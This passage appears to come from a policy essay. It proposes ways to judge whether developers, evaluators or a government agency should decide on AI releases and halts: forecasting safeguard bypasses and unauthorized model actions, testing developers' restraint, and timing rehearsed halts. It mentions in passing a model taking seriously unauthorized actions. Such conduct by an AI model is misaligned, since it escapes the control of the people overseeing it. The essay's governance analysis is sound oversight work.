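Catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to show who judges their risk best, but forecasts of smaller incidents could. Before each release, the developer, an embedded evaluator and a government agency might each record how likely they think it is that someone will bypass the safeguards within 90 days, or that the model will take a seriously unauthorized action. After 20 or 30 releases, comparing the forecasts with what happened would show who tended to be right. If the developers' forecasts were consistently too optimistic and the evaluators' were not, that would be a strong reason to take the decision away from developers. If the agency did no better than chance, that would be a reason to leave technical findings to someone else, though it would not answer the objection to letting developers decide when people outside the company bear the risk.

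It also matters how each side behaves when restraint goes against its own interests. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The pauses that companies have disclosed so far lasted weeks, and the companies expected to resume. If a developer abandoned a finished, profitable model while its rivals sold similar ones, that would be much better evidence that developers can be trusted to decide against training or release. The equivalent for a government would be to halt a company it favours and publish reasons that independent experts later find sound.

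The speed of a halt is easy to measure. Officials and developers could rehearse one and time how long it takes, after an evaluator's warning, to restrict a model through an agency, through a court and by the company's own decision. If the agency took two days and the court took two months, Congress would have good reason to let the agency act first and have a judge review the order afterwards.
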